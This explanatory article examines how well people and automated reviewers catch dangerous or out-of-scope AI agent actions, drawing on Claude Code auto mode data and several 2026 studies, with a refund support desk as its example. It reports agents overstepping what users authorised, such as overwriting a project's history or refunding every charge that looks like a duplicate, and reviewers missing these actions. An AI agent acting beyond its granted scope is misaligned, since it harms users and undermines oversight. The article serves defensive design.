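Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a study in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one routine permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

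Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, which uses a separate model to allow or block each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
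|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The testers were not working in their own codebases, and a developer who might lose a week's work would presumably check commands more carefully. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. Its report doesn't list the commands or explain how they were chosen, so they may have suited auto mode's rules. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the report doesn't give the number of safe commands that the testers or auto mode blocked during the study.

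Fatigue may not explain all of the drop from 17% to 5%, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The 14% catch rate is so low that it would probably still be poor without these problems. If anything, knowing about the evaluation should have made the testers more careful.

The result may not apply to payments. "Refund €480 for charge B" is much easier to understand than a shell command, and reviewers caught a higher share of bad actions in two smaller experiments with everyday actions.

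| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers judging coding commands | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, plain prompt | 20 volunteers judging emails, shared documents and purchasing | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry judging purchases, messages and deletions | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

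The 59.6% figure may understate how careful Yan's participants were. The bad requests were for actions that went beyond the assigned task. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved, perhaps because they found it helpful. Participants blocked about two thirds of the other bad requests, including a $12 insurance policy and a $25 lounge pass.

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the gap, but the share of bad requests probably matters. Someone who has just refused two requests is likely to look for a third. If only 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, the support desk is closer to Anthropic's study in this respect. But reviewing refunds is the supervisor's job, while the testers were trying to finish another task. A €2 review is worthwhile only if the supervisor catches at least about 21% of bad refunds. That threshold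 lies between Anthropic's result and the other two, so the support desk has to measure its own catch rate.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

That may be true, but the approval rate can't show it, because most requests deserve approval. Suppose two supervisors each review 1,000 refunds, of which 20 are wrong:

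| | Careful supervisor | Careless supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds refused | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Correct refunds refused | 12 of 980 | 27 of 980 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Automated reviewers don't get tired, but their approval rate can be even higher. OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, approves 99.1% of requests from the company's own staff. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a test in which the same reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions.

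Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of single actions. The same users are willing to say no to plans, which makes the low rate for single actions look more suspicious. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have spotted a danger. They also see the plan before the work begins, when they have a reason to read it, whereas permission prompts interrupt the work.

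Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of mishandled files, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking.

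### Why attention fades

Researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites Mackworth's work on the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to notice rare events during long periods of monitoring. It also cites the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false alarms. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises other studies, which found that few people read the permission screens on their phones and that people tend to accept dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate.

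Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion without checking it against other evidence, is a separate problem. A refund supervisor could see hundreds of correct refunds, all on identical screens and each with a fluent explanation from the model.

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports a survey of 107 software practitioners on how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People seem to save their attention for requests that look risky, which is sensible but doesn't help them catch an incorrect refund that looks like any other.

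Records of actual reviews show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

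Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but they acknowledge that the agents may have improved, and they did not measure code quality. The drop in comments is also weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change. Some of the extra approvals may reflect justified trust in the agents.

### Automated review before human review

An automated reviewer can reduce the number of requests that people see. In Claude Code's auto mode, as first described, some actions, such as reading files and editing them inside the project, skip the reviewer. A model checks the rest in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model reviews that action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

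In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4% but also let through more of the dangerous actions. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history, and a user who says "please sort out my payments" hasn't authorised it to refund every charge that looks like a duplicate.

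If a filter did equally well on 1,000 refunds, 20 of them wrong, it would block about 17 wrong refunds and 4 correct ones. The supervisor would then read 21 requests, most of them wrong, instead of 1,000 that were nearly all correct. The other three wrong refunds would go out without anyone seeing them.

In Anthropic's study, the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. If auto mode had instead sent each of those commands to the tester as an ordinary prompt for a final decision, only 137 dangerous commands (13%) would have stayed blocked. If either auto mode or the tester could block a command, 943 (89.6%) would have been blocked.

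The testers didn't know what auto mode had decided, and a warning that gave a reason would probably have made them more careful. Even so, the support desk shouldn't let a supervisor release a blocked refund with one click. It could require the supervisor to record which order each charge paid for. In LangGraph, the filter would be a node before `approve`. In CrewAI, it would be a hook that runs before the approval hook.

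Claude Code returns blocked actions to the agent, which usually finds a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to manual approval. The most troublesome sessions are therefore left to human reviewers, who did worse than the automated reviewer in Anthropic's study.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

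Anthropic now starts new Claude Code sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The company still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. In the earlier post, it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

### When the reviewer doesn't know the limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found much worse results. It used 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not, such as being asked to delete old files without being told whose. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because the reviewer never checked file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. But among the 160 actions it did check, it missed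 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% error rate. The results show that an error rate measured on one kind of work can greatly underestimate the rate on another.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code and recorded every action the agents submitted for review. Each task's reference answer specified what the agent could change. By that standard, 143 of the recorded actions were out of scope, meaning the user had not authorised them.

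In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that nobody had given the reviewers. The rule appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent's tools had returned.

The researchers then added a short statement of the missing limits to each request. One statement allowed deleting only files in the development area that belonged to a particular user and component. They resubmitted the recorded actions to the same reviewers without carrying them out.

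| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs, and the drop in its wrongly blocked actions could be due to chance. All the other improvements were statistically significant. Normally, a stricter reviewer catches more bad actions but also blocks more good ones. Here both kinds of error fell, because the reviewer had the information it needed to tell good actions from bad ones.

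Using a stronger model was much less effective. The stronger reviewers for Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions than the standard ones. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the same change increased the number blocked from 23 to 134.

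The statements helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits included, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The support desk should therefore write its limits into the agent's instructions as well as the reviewer's:

```
Refund a charge only if:
- it belongs to the customer who opened this ticket
- another charge has the same amount and the same date
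- the two charges do not belong to separate orders
- nothing in the customer's message suggests a separate purchase
```

A reviewer also needs the facts to apply such rules. When an agent cancelled a computing job by its ID, the command didn't show who owned the job. In tests with several models, reviewers that had the rules but not the earlier tool results missed 60% of the wrong cancellations, compared with 4% when they had both. Similarly, the ID in a call to refund "charge B" doesn't show whether the charge belongs to a separate order.

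Anthropic leaves tool results out of its reviewer's input because they may contain prompt injections. It also found that the reviewer was less accurate when the input included both tool results and the agent's own messages. For refunds, ordinary code could look up the orders and give the reviewer only their IDs, dates and amounts, which leaves little room for injected instructions.

Some errors remained even with clear rules. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and it allowed 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. A reviewer that applied the same reasoning to refunds might let a wrong €50 payment through. The rules therefore need to specify that low risk doesn't make up for missing permission.

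Yang and colleagues took their statements from the reference answers, so the statements were complete and correct. A company's own rules will have gaps, and the study doesn't show how well reviewers handle those gaps.

### Fewer requests

The obvious way to reduce fatigue is to ask people less often. According to OpenAI, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide advises developers who get too many routine requests to adjust the agent's sandbox first, so that safe work needs no review, rather than teach the reviewer to keep approving the same requests.

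Fewer requests don't necessarily improve decisions. One group in Yan's experiment had a model approve the actions it considered safe, which reduced the prompts from 18 to 10. Participants in this group still saw all seven bad requests but blocked 53.9% of them, slightly less than the 59.6% in the group that reviewed every request by hand. Those who had written their own rules blocked an even smaller share, yet felt just as much in control.

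The study took participants about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up. Reducing the number of requests may help more over a full working day, but Yan's results don't show that. The results suggest that people also approve bad requests for other reasons, such as not realising what an action will do.

### Showing the effect of an action

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products give reviewers little information, showing a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how much reviewers benefit from more information. Each of its 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to judge six bad requests and six good ones.

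| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Providing the evidence accounted for most of the improvement. Spelling out the combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Spelling it out made no difference for bad requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30.

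A refund screen with this much detail would take the supervisor longer to read and might lead them to refuse a few more correct refunds. A wrong summary could also mislead them, so the screen should link each statement to the record behind it.

A preview is more reliable if software observes a command's effects instead of predicting them. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an automated reviewer that runs each command in a sandbox, examines what changed, and then keeps or undoes the result. In tests where an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly destroyed files, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with the new reviewer, compared with at least 35.3% for the six existing systems. The new reviewer also blocked 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool. A preview based on predicted effects also reduced harm, but didn't reduce the number of safe commands blocked.

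Software can't test a real refund this way, because it can't take back money that has left the company. It can instead apply the refund to a copy of the company's records and show the resulting balances. That would reveal an order left unpaid, but not whether the customer's brother had placed that order.

### Plan review and second approvers

Less evidence supports plan review. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not how often they notice a dangerous step, and a refund plan may not identify the charge.

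A second approver helps less if both people tend to miss the same bad actions. If each independently catches 13.6% of them, together they catch about 25%. In Anthropic's study, however, the human and automated reviewers tended to miss the same commands. The testers blocked 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Two supervisors looking at the same screen may have even more misses in common, and each may rely on the other to check. It would be better for one of them to start from the order records, without seeing the agent's explanation or the other's decision.

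### Measuring the catch rate

Companies can also watch for signs that reviewers are paying less attention. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, but they didn't test these suggestions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether people disagree with the agent less over time, though a drop in disagreement could also mean that the agent has improved.

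The support desk can test this most directly by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. It can mix invented wrong refunds into the supervisor's queue, connected to a harmless copy of `issue_refund`, and count how many the supervisor refuses. The invented refunds should resemble real mistakes, such as confusing two orders at the same price, and some should appear late in a shift. If the supervisor catches 45 of 50, the true catch rate is probably between 79% and 96%. If the supervisor catches only 7, it is probably between 7% and 26%, and the company shouldn't rely on approval to stop wrong refunds.
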